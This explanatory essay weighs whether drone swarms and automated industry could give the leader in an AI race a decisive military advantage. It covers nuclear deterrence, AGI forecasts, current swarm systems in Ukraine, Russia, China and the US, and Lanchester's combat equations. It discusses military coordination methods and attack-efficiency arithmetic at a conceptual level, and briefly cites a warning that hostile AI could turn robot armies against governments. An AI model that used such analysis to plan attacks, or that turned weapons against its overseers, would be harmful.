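# How drone swarms and automated industry could give one side a decisive military advantage in an AI race

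## The claim that automated industry could decide a war

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and above all to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Companies do most of the building, but security analysts are concerned with the rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treat the race as part of a wider strategic contest between the two. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) took this as a sign that the pro-racing view was gaining influence in American politics.

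AGI means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. This includes designing a part, scheduling a production line or writing control software, but not physical work such as lifting or welding. The definition includes cost because AI that did an engineer's job for ten times the engineer's pay would change industry little. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has discussed the economics of automation in several interviews, expects AI to meet the cost condition easily. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour would earn back its price in a few weeks. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

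One way automated industry could decide a war is through better weapons. In a document on international security, OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. In that scenario, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines began its first patrol, detection science would be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired.

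The leader in an AI race could also gain a military advantage by building more weapons, not just better ones. If AI can run factories and robots, and the robots can build more factories and robots, the leader's output might grow until no rival could match it. Most writers combine the two routes, but they have different requirements. Better weapons require discoveries, while building more of them takes ore, electricity, machine tools and time. Greater numbers would matter even if each drone were no better than the enemy's.

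### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Later writers have applied the term to lesser advantages. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses it for a position of unrivalled dominance in which competitors are greatly outmatched militarily. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies it to a state that could knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing mostly avoid the phrase. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company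 Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner wrote of a decisive economic and military advantage.

A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat or disarm a rival, whatever the rival does, with losses the leader would accept. This is narrower than Bostrom's idea because it concerns one rival, not the world. The definition still excludes a force that could win only by losing several of its own cities, or one whose edge would disappear once the enemy dispersed its launchers or struck first.

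Much confusion in this debate comes from treating four different thresholds as one. The lowest is winning a battle, which an army can do repeatedly and still lose the war. The second is winning a conventional war, as the American-led coalition did against Iraq in 1991. The third, disarming a nuclear rival, is a different kind of task because the attacker has to destroy or intercept nearly every warhead, and a few surviving warheads may be enough to make the attack a disaster. The highest is dominating all states, including those that stayed out of the fighting.

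Most sceptics base their objection on the difference between winning a conventional war and overcoming a nuclear deterrent. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, treats it as plausible that the first country with AGI could prevail in live military conflict, perhaps against all other countries together, but makes an exception for nuclear arsenals. The reason is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that, for as long as nuclear deterrence has existed, states have found it hard to impose their political preferences in full on nuclear-armed rivals. A country whose drones could win any conventional war might still be unable to dictate terms to an enemy whose nuclear-armed submarines it could not find.

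Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

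The four years after the Second World War, when only the United States had atomic bombs, offer a good test of these definitions. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that one option seriously discussed was to build up the arsenal and then threaten, and if necessary carry out, a nuclear strike to stop anyone else from building bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann each supported some version of this. In 1946 the United States tried a milder course, the Baruch plan, which offered to give up the monopoly to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

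The United States had a large lead but did not achieve domination. Either it had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it, or it never had one.

American officers studied a version of this question in May 1949, while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assessed the atomic offensive in the current war plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They assumed that bombers would deliver every bomb in the plan to seventy Soviet urban areas over about thirty days. They estimated that this would cause as many as 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties, and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could eventually repair. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. They also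 thought Soviet forces would still be able to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East without serious impairment, although fuel shortages would wear them down afterwards.

The assumption about delivery favoured the attacker, which makes the result more striking. But the committee judged only the opening month, and it rated the bomb highly as the only means of doing serious damage quickly. The former naval officer Hessler argued publicly, in *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!*, that atomic weapons could wreck cities and still fail to stop an aggressor. He drew on surveys of wartime bombing.

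A contributor to the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and could have prevented the Soviet bomb, but held back because killing millions of people outside self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. On this view, what counts as decisive depends partly on the leader's values. That seems right, and it is why the definition of a decisive military advantage has to mention acceptable cost. Under that definition, the American nuclear monopoly was not decisive on either view. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons for most of the period, but its army could overrun American allies, which was also a deterrent.

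Four years is also longer than the leads that writers on AI now call decisive, which range from a few months to two or three years. They reply that AI would bring far more change each year than there was in the 1940s. Their argument then depends on the speed of growth, because a lead of a year or two would otherwise be worth very little.

### Five premises

For automated industry to decide a war between major powers, five things have to be true:

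1. AI automates physical production as well as office work.
2. Production then grows fast enough to turn a lead in time into a lead in output.
3. The output becomes usable military force without needing soldiers in proportion.
4. Mass overcomes the defender.
5. The rival cannot copy, stop or deter the leader in time.

Any of these could fail even if the ones above it held. AI might design excellent robots that nobody can manufacture in quantity. Or robots might spread through industry while growth stayed modest. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. The faster the growth, the larger the advantage from being a year ahead on the same path. A country with that lead would have 3 percent more output than its rival if output grew by 3 percent a year, but twice as much if output doubled every year.

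Drones also need targets, communications, transport and repair before they are useful in war, and people do most of that work today. Even then, a larger force does not always beat a smaller one. Attackers have traditionally wanted three to five times the defender's strength to dislodge an entrenched army. The premise about the rival is the broadest of the five, because any one of several responses by the rival would make it false. The rival could steal the designs, bomb the factories before they had multiplied, or keep enough nuclear weapons safe to deter an attack.

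If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 33 percent chance of holding. At 90 percent each, the chance is 59 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but an argument can sound plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

Even if the industrial argument is wrong, AI might lead to dominance in other ways. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking might disable an older military before any robot factory existed. Tom Davidson of Forethought has explored whether a country could become dominant by outgrowing the others economically, without fighting.

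### Who has made the argument

Shulman described the industrial steps on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. AI would first operate machines that computers can already control, then direct human workers through phones and headsets while robots were scarce. Carmakers would convert to making robots, much as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would equal a billion human-sized robots. Robots would then build the factories and more robots, and the stock of both would double in months.

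In the second half of the interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that a major power left out of such an expansion "would be helpless before another one that had undergone it". Shulman was warning that governments that distrust one another might authorise robot armies that hostile AI could later turn against them. Shulman discussed the economics and the security consequences at greater length with Wiblin and Harris (2024) in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

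Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the claim in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues that the leader would have "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones" and enough of an advantage to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. A lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and a lead of months might be enough. But the growth Aschenbrenner calls plausible, tens of percent a year, is far slower than Shulman's. At 30 percent a year, a two-year lead gives the leader about 1.7 times the rival's output, which is useful in a long war but far from overwhelming. Aschenbrenner allows up to a decade for the economic gap to become crushing. The claims about short leads therefore depend mainly on better weapons, with the quantity of weapons mattering later.

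Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought is more cautious, covering economic dominance and deliberately leaving aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent its inventions from spreading through trade, copying, hiring or theft. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They also raised the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but then build things with it faster than the winner. If that is possible, reaching AGI first matters less than most discussion of an AI race assumes.

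### Why the question now looks near

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines for advanced AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of its authors expect 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster's model had given less than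 a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In January its published forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a story in *The Guardian*. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts this sensitive to new evidence could move later again.

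They also concern cognitive work, which can provide an automated economy's designers and managers but not its machines. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo predicts, much as Shulman does, that superintelligent systems would pour resources into robotics and convert car plants, creating a robot economy within months. METR's estimate is not evidence that this would happen. Critics reject the timing altogether. In the Antena 3 account, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismisses the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario as fiction, and the risk expert Malcolm Murray expects the real world's enormous inertia to hold back any complete transformation of society.

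## What a drone swarm is and what exists today

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate and adapt together, so that one person can direct many of them. Most of today's drones need soldiers in proportion to their number. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article in *The Straits Times*. For automated industry to decide a war, drones would have to fight without that many people, and swarming is the usual proposal for reducing the number.

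### Four meanings of "swarm"

Most people use the word more loosely. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, in *Drone Swarms* (2026), calls it one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine. It can refer to any of these:

- Many remotely piloted drones, where any coordination happens between the pilots.
- A pre-programmed salvo, where planners fix the routes and timing before launch and the drones do not communicate.
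- A deconflicted group, where a simple rule stops the drones from all choosing the same target.
- A cooperative swarm, where the drones share what they detect and reassign tasks among themselves as the situation changes.

Only the cooperative swarm fits the definition above. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb badly damaged Russia's strategic air bases in June 2025, but it was not a cooperative swarm. Its 117 drones were first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and Militarnyi attributes their success to eighteen months of human planning. Russia's attacks with Iranian-designed Shahed drones are pre-programmed salvos. Hundreds may fly in one night, mixed with decoys, but Militarnyi found no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. A salvo of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, in service for more than twenty years, is a deconflicted group.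 When a crew fires several, one missile attacks the highest-priority target, another attacks the next, and so on.

### How drones coordinate

Coordination can come from simple rules. In Craig Reynolds's computer model of flocking, each simulated bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to them, and the birds form a flock without a leader. *Designing for Doctrine*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, proposes building military swarms in much the same way.

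Flocking rules keep drones together but do not determine which drone attacks what. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, set out four options in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). A central planner can collect all the data and give each drone its task. This finds good plans quickly, but it takes a lot of bandwidth and fails if the enemy cuts the link. A hierarchy spreads the planning over "squad" leaders. Drones can also vote or hold an auction, which needs less bandwidth. In an auction, each drone might calculate a bid for a target from its distance and remaining battery, then broadcast it, and the lowest bidder would get the job. If that drone stopped transmitting, the others could auction its target again. Drones can also react only to what they observe their neighbours doing. This needs no radio, though the group may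 be slower to settle on a good plan.

In all these designs, a human commander still sets the goal. Less detailed orders help the swarm cope with surprises and broken communications, but they make it harder to predict what any one drone will do.

### What coordination and autonomy add

*Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) distinguishes a swarm, whose drones cooperate, from a "deluge" of drones that do not. A swarm could attack from several directions at once, or repair its own communications network by moving drones into the gaps. Its drones could combine their sensors over a wide area, fake the movements of a larger force, and vote on whether an object is a target. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were at the front in Ukraine, mostly under remote control and hardly cooperating. Even if each could find its own target, Scharre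 said, 10,000 drones hunting independently would be very different from 10,000 working together.

A simple calculation shows how much coordination can matter. Suppose 200 drones attack 100 targets, and each drone has an even chance of destroying the target it attacks. If every drone picks a target at random, some targets may be attacked several times and others not at all, and the attack destroys about 63 on average. If planners assign two drones to each target before launch, it destroys 75. If the drones attack in turn, and each chooses a target that is still intact, it destroys about 97. Destroying 97 with fixed assignments would take about 500 drones. The calculation overstates the swarm's advantage because it assumes that drones can tell a hit from a miss and can wait their turn. Even so, good coordination could help as much as a large increase in production.

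Some benefits that people credit to swarms, such as resistance to jamming, come from the autonomy of individual drones. In November 2025, a Ukrainian FPV drone hit a Russian tank after losing its communications link, according to Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert. A person had chosen the target, and the drone's software steered the final approach. No other drone was involved. A cooperative swarm may be easier to jam than a set of fully independent drones, because its members usually have to exchange radio messages.

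Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian drone-autonomy company The Fourth Law, calls swarms "totally overhyped" in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an AFP report, and says that navigation, target selection and attack all need to be automated for every kind of drone. Azhnyuk competes with companies that sell swarm software, but is right about staffing. Ten thousand independent drones would waste more of their attacks than ten thousand cooperating ones, but they would need no more pilots.

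### What has been used in combat

Russia's V2U attack drone, in use since early 2025, is highly autonomous but has only basic coordination. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* describes a version that navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Operators could also fly that version by hand over a mobile phone network. McAuliffe reports that examples recovered in late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so nobody could have been controlling them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

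Russia's V2U drones coordinate by sight. Their wings have different colours, which set the order of attack. If a drone detects that the one ahead has missed, it takes over the target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. Russia has sent V2Us out in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The suggestion that they can swarm comes from one Ukrainian expert, Serhii Beskrestnov, and Ukrainian military intelligence did not address it. On the available evidence, V2Us operate as a deconflicted group with a limited ability to reassign targets.

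Ukraine's systems rely more on radio. Pasika, made by Sine Engineering, lets FPV drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in contact with one another, until the operator assigns their targets. A National Guard operator told *The Economist* that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for drones flown one at a time.

The system built by Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, is closer to a cooperative swarm. In a combat mission reported in September 2025, one operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. Militarnyi reports that the system can divide up roles, adjust routes and react to losses without a separate human command for each decision. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

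It is harder to say how much Swarmer's customers use this in combat. Alex Fink, the company's US chief executive, says that early versions have been in action since April 2024. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions, but that figure does not show how many involved drones cooperating with one another. In some missions, human pilots take over for the attack itself. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told AFP in 2026 that swarms were still being tested. Militarnyi judged in August 2026 that neither side had yet used true swarms on a large scale, which seems the safest reading.

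The earliest claimed use of a swarm in combat was in Gaza in 2021, when Israel used drones to track Hamas rocket crews. It is unclear how those drones communicated, so they could belong almost anywhere on this scale.

### Demonstrations and plans

The largest groups have appeared in Chinese demonstrations. In January 2026 China's state broadcaster said that one soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. The drones, launched by a system called Swarm I, would divide up the tasks of scouting, jamming, acting as decoys and attacking. In March the broadcaster showed a newer system, Atlas, picking out a command vehicle from three similar targets and striking it. Each Atlas launcher carries 48 drones and one command vehicle can manage 96, but SlashGear's *China's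 New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that all of this comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned company whose logo appears on the Atlas launcher, describes swarms more cautiously than the broadcasts do. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises an article in which the company warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature, but says work remains on detecting small targets in cluttered surroundings, combining different types of vehicle, and adapting tactics against an opponent. The company has an interest in promoting its products, so these admissions are more informative than the broadcasts.

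Western demonstrations have been smaller. In one by the American company Auterion, an operator marked five points on an image of an old British tank, and five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk (InternetUA, *Bloomberg*, 2026, retelling a Bloomberg report). Auterion says its software can also pass a lost drone's target to another drone, but in this test the operator assigned the targets. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reports that the army experimented for eight weeks with a swarm of eight.

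The United States plans to add swarming to LUCAS, a one-way attack drone based on the Shahed that costs about $35,000. American forces fired large numbers of them at Iran in the first strikes of the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine* (2026). The Pentagon chose the swarming software later. In May, Shield AI (2026) announced that it would install its Hivemind software on LUCAS and that a single operator would command a swarm in a demonstration that autumn. A Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* called this only an initial step to integrate and assess the software. According to HuffPost Greece, the operator in the demonstration would control a lead drone and the rest would follow, which is well short of drones reassigning tasks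 among themselves.

Hivemind has since flown larger aircraft. It flew several of the US Air Force's new combat drones in formation for the first time and had them practise long-range air combat, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

### Why the number of operators matters

Robots may soon be able to build drones close to the front. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract for the robotics company Machina to prove that it can make LUCAS drones at remote sites. Such factories would increase the supply of drones but not the number of people available to operate them.

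The number of drones an army can use at once is the number of trained people it has divided by the number each drone needs. If each drone needs six people, 60,000 people can keep 10,000 drones in action, and a million drones would take six million people, far more than any country has in its active armed forces. Doubling factory output would replace losses faster but would not increase the number of drones in action at once. Pre-programmed salvos largely avoid this limit, which is why Russia can launch hundreds of Shahed drones in a night. However, a drone that flies to fixed coordinates cannot hunt a moving vehicle.

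Claims that one soldier controls 200 drones count only the person at the controls. Other people still have to transport, charge, arm and launch the drones, and repair any that return. Suppose 60,000 people run 10,000 drones in crews of six, with one pilot per crew. Software that replaces the pilots completely would let the same number of people run 12,000 drones. Larger gains require automating the physical work as well, or designing systems that don't need it. One-way drones need no recovery, and HuffPost Greece describes a container that can launch up to 100 small drones.

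Even partial automation can help. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that plans routes for a group of cargo drones and flies them without satellite navigation. The operator steers each one by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not give crew numbers, and dropping supplies is easier than attacking an enemy who is trying to hide.

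Human approval of targets could become the next bottleneck. Ukrainian guidelines require a person to verify each target, McAuliffe writes, while Russia considers a drone to be under human control if someone can set its parameters or switch it off. If checking a target took 30 seconds, one operator would need 100 minutes to approve targets for 200 drones, and the swarm would lose the advantage of attacking all at once. An army could add more operators or let the software decide. Software would be faster, but it would have to recognise targets reliably.

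### What still fails

In May 2025, seven Russian V2U autonomous drones circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the market, according to Beskrestnov's account in Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. In July 2026, a Russian drone whose software chose the final point of impact killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It is hard to know from outside whether either attack was a recognition error or an intended strike. Scharre warns more generally that AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data, and that an enemy has every reason to create such situations. Fink and Westlake add that autonomy can make the consequences of bad intelligence worse, since there may be little chance to correct a mistake once communications fail.

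Communications also limit the size of a swarm. *The Economist* reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to be two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to scale. The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of drones, from 3 links among 3 drones to 300 among 25 and 19,900 among 200. Real networks do not link every pair directly, but relaying messages between drones takes time and uses the same radio spectrum.

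A country with millions of cheap short-range drones would still have to bring them close to the enemy. The small drones in the container launcher fly 80 to 150 kilometres, depending on the battery, and carry little more than two kilograms. *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* reports that a V2U can stay up for two hours at no more than 100 kilometres an hour, so it cannot fly much beyond 200 kilometres. It is also slow enough for Ukrainian interceptor drones to catch. LUCAS flies farther, about half the Shahed's range of more than 1,600 kilometres, but it costs several times as much as the $8,000 attack drones that carry Shield AI's software in Ukraine.

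Progress in AI would remove some of these limits sooner than others. Scharre expects swarming warfare to arrive over several decades, but said so before the rapid AI progress of 2026. Coordination and target recognition are mostly software problems, and AI already helps to write the software. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Russian developers had used its model Claude to write code for a swarm of strike drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026). Better code could cut the number of pilots needed within months of its release. Longer range and automated ground crews would also require building and delivering new hardware.

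## When many cheap drones beat fewer, better weapons

An army with enough people, or good enough software, to run a million drones might still have to beat an enemy with fewer but better weapons. Military theorists have long tried to work out how far greater numbers can make up for lower quality. They often start with a pair of equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised during the First World War.

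### Lanchester's square law and linear law

Suppose that N cheap aircraft fight Q better ones. Each cheap aircraft destroys n enemies a minute, and each of the better ones destroys q. If every aircraft can always find a target, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dN/dt = −qQ

dQ/dt = −nN

The first equation gives the rate at which the cheap side loses aircraft, and the second gives the rate for the better side. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one by the other to remove time, which leaves nN dN = qQ dQ. Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

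nN² − qQ² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so the cheap side's numbers can never fall to zero and it must win. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is called the square law. The numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles the shots it fires and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

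The linear law applies when neither side can aim. If two armies each shell a wood where the other is hiding, a shell is more likely to hit someone when the wood holds more soldiers. Each side's losses then depend on the product of the two armies' sizes, and nN − qQ stays constant, so doubling a force only doubles its strength. Lanchester also applied the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand fighting, where soldiers at the back could not reach the enemy. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, attributes the shift from the linear law to the square law to machine guns and artillery, which made a force twice as large four times as deadly rather than twice as powerful.

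If the enemy's weapons become twice as effective, a side that relies on numbers needs 41 percent more weapons to keep up under Lanchester's square law and 100 percent more under his linear law. According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting skill only under the square law.

### RAND's case for cheaper aircraft

In January 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). One of the four competitions is quantity against quality. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the central example, in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone.

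Under the square law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, which is the number of drones left when the last fighter is destroyed. Under the linear law, the fighters' strength is 2,700 and the drones' is 950, so the fighters win with about 194 left.

With more than three drones shooting at each fighter, the 300 fighters in this battle destroy 646 drones before they are all lost, a little over two kills per loss. ScienceBlog describes each fighter as killing nine enemies for every fighter lost, which would be true only if the two sides had equal numbers. A high kill ratio in small engagements can therefore be a poor guide to a large one.

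The ratio of nine to one comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Since the square root of nine is three, more than three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to win. Burdette and colleagues think nine to one is probably about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. But an earlier RAND analysis of an air war with China, which History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses, gave the American side an advantage of 27 to 1. Offsetting that would take 5.2 times as many aircraft, and the larger force still won in that analysis.

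In the past, the side that relied on numbers often had to spend more in total. RAND's main argument is that AI could reverse this. If a drone costs a fifth as much as a fighter, the same budget buys five times as many, and under the square law that can offset a quality advantage of up to 25 to 1. When both sides spend the same amount, the side with the cheaper weapons wins if the price ratio exceeds the square root of the quality ratio. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At those prices, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 J-20s, about a third less than the 300 fighters they defeat. A price ratio of 4.7 can offset a quality ratio of 22 to 1, though not quite 27 to 1. Under the linear law, the price ratio would have to exceed the quality ratio itself, so 4.7 would fall well short of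 offsetting a quality ratio of nine to 1.

The savings could also go beyond a lower purchase price. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or training flights, so an air force could store it for years and test it occasionally, as it does with missiles.

This argument's two main numbers come from different aircraft, which weakens it. The 4.7 comes from comparing a Valkyrie-like drone with a J-20, and the nine from comparing two fighters from 1945. An Me 262 pilot had to come close enough to a Mustang to use guns, where the Mustang could shoot back. A modern stealth fighter may be able to fire missiles from too far away for a simple drone to detect it. If the drones hardly ever get a shot, n is close to zero, and no affordable number of them will win. Under the square law, many cheap aircraft can beat fewer, better ones at lower cost, but this result only helps a buyer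 who knows how good the cheap aircraft are.

### When numbers count for less

The square law assumes that all the forces on both sides fight at once. If the drones in RAND's example fought in two groups of 475, one after the other, the 300 fighters would destroy both groups and have about 200 fighters left. MacKay shows that splitting a force into equal groups that fight one after another divides its strength by the number of groups. This is a serious problem for short-range drones, which may reach the battle in batches because they start from different places. A faster opponent can also choose when to fight and when to leave. Drones that coordinate well would have a better chance of arriving together.

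Crowding has a similar effect. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), one version of the model follows the square law while forces are small, then changes to the linear law as they grow and combat becomes a series of one-on-one fights. A hundred drones cannot all attack one tank at once, and those waiting only give the enemy more targets. Similarly, MacKay argues that when a small, technologically superior force faces a very large one, at least the early part of the battle can follow the linear law, because the smaller force finds targets everywhere while most of its opponents cannot use their weapons against it.

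Weapons that hit many drones at once are even worse for the larger side. Suppose the defenders use an area weapon, such as a burst of microwaves, that kills more drones when they are packed more densely, while the drones still aim at one target at a time. Dividing the loss equations as before gives a constant in which the number of defenders is squared and the number of drones is not, so doubling the defenders quadruples their strength, while doubling the drones only doubles theirs.

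Real battles fit none of these equations well. MacKay reports only partial success in attempts to fit either law to Kursk and the Ardennes, two large battles of the Second World War. That may be because the equations describe one continuous mass fight, while most battles consist of many small ones. Air combat does not follow the square law at the tactical level either, even though Lanchester had it in mind, according to Horwood, MacKay and Price's study of several air campaigns in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*. The pattern they found differs between attack and defence. This casts doubt on RAND's worked example, which is an air battle.

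Other researchers have estimated the exponent from past battles. It is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. At that value, numbers would matter less than effectiveness. Different battles give very different values, so none of them can predict the next war, but they do show how much depends on the law. The table shows what a side that starts with equal numbers would need to offset a ninefold advantage in quality.

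| Assumption | Numbers needed for each better aircraft | Cheap aircraft needed against 300 | Doublings of the cheap force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law (exponent 2) | 3 | 900 | 1.6 |
| Linear law (exponent 1) | 9 | 2,700 | 3.2 |
| Hartley's battles (exponent 0.7) | 23 | about 6,900 | 4.5 |

The difference between 900 aircraft and 6,900 could decide whether the plan is feasible for an ordinary economy, but it would mean a delay of about three years for an economy whose output doubled every year. If automated industry grew that fast and the rival's forces did not change, the dispute over Lanchester's laws would matter more for when numbers became overwhelming than for whether they did.

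Tactics can matter as much as numbers or equipment. Scharre (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Scharre concludes that methods usually make the difference. Britain, for example, developed aircraft carriers first but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation. In ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that the side with greater numbers is generally more likely to win a war, though smaller, better-trained armies have won many times. A leader that built a huge drone force in a year or two would have had little time to learn how to use it.

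### Mass and deadlock in Ukraine

Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, according to Scharre, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's, so the gap comes more from priorities and industrial habits than from wealth. Drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery used to.

The best recent figures on defence come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success. Between 22 and 28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range attack drones and decoys, about 273 a day. Ukraine shot down or suppressed about 83 percent of them, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. More than 300 still got through, though some of those will have been decoys or will have missed. On one night early in November, 39 of 193 drones got past the defences and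 Ukraine recorded strikes at 26 locations.

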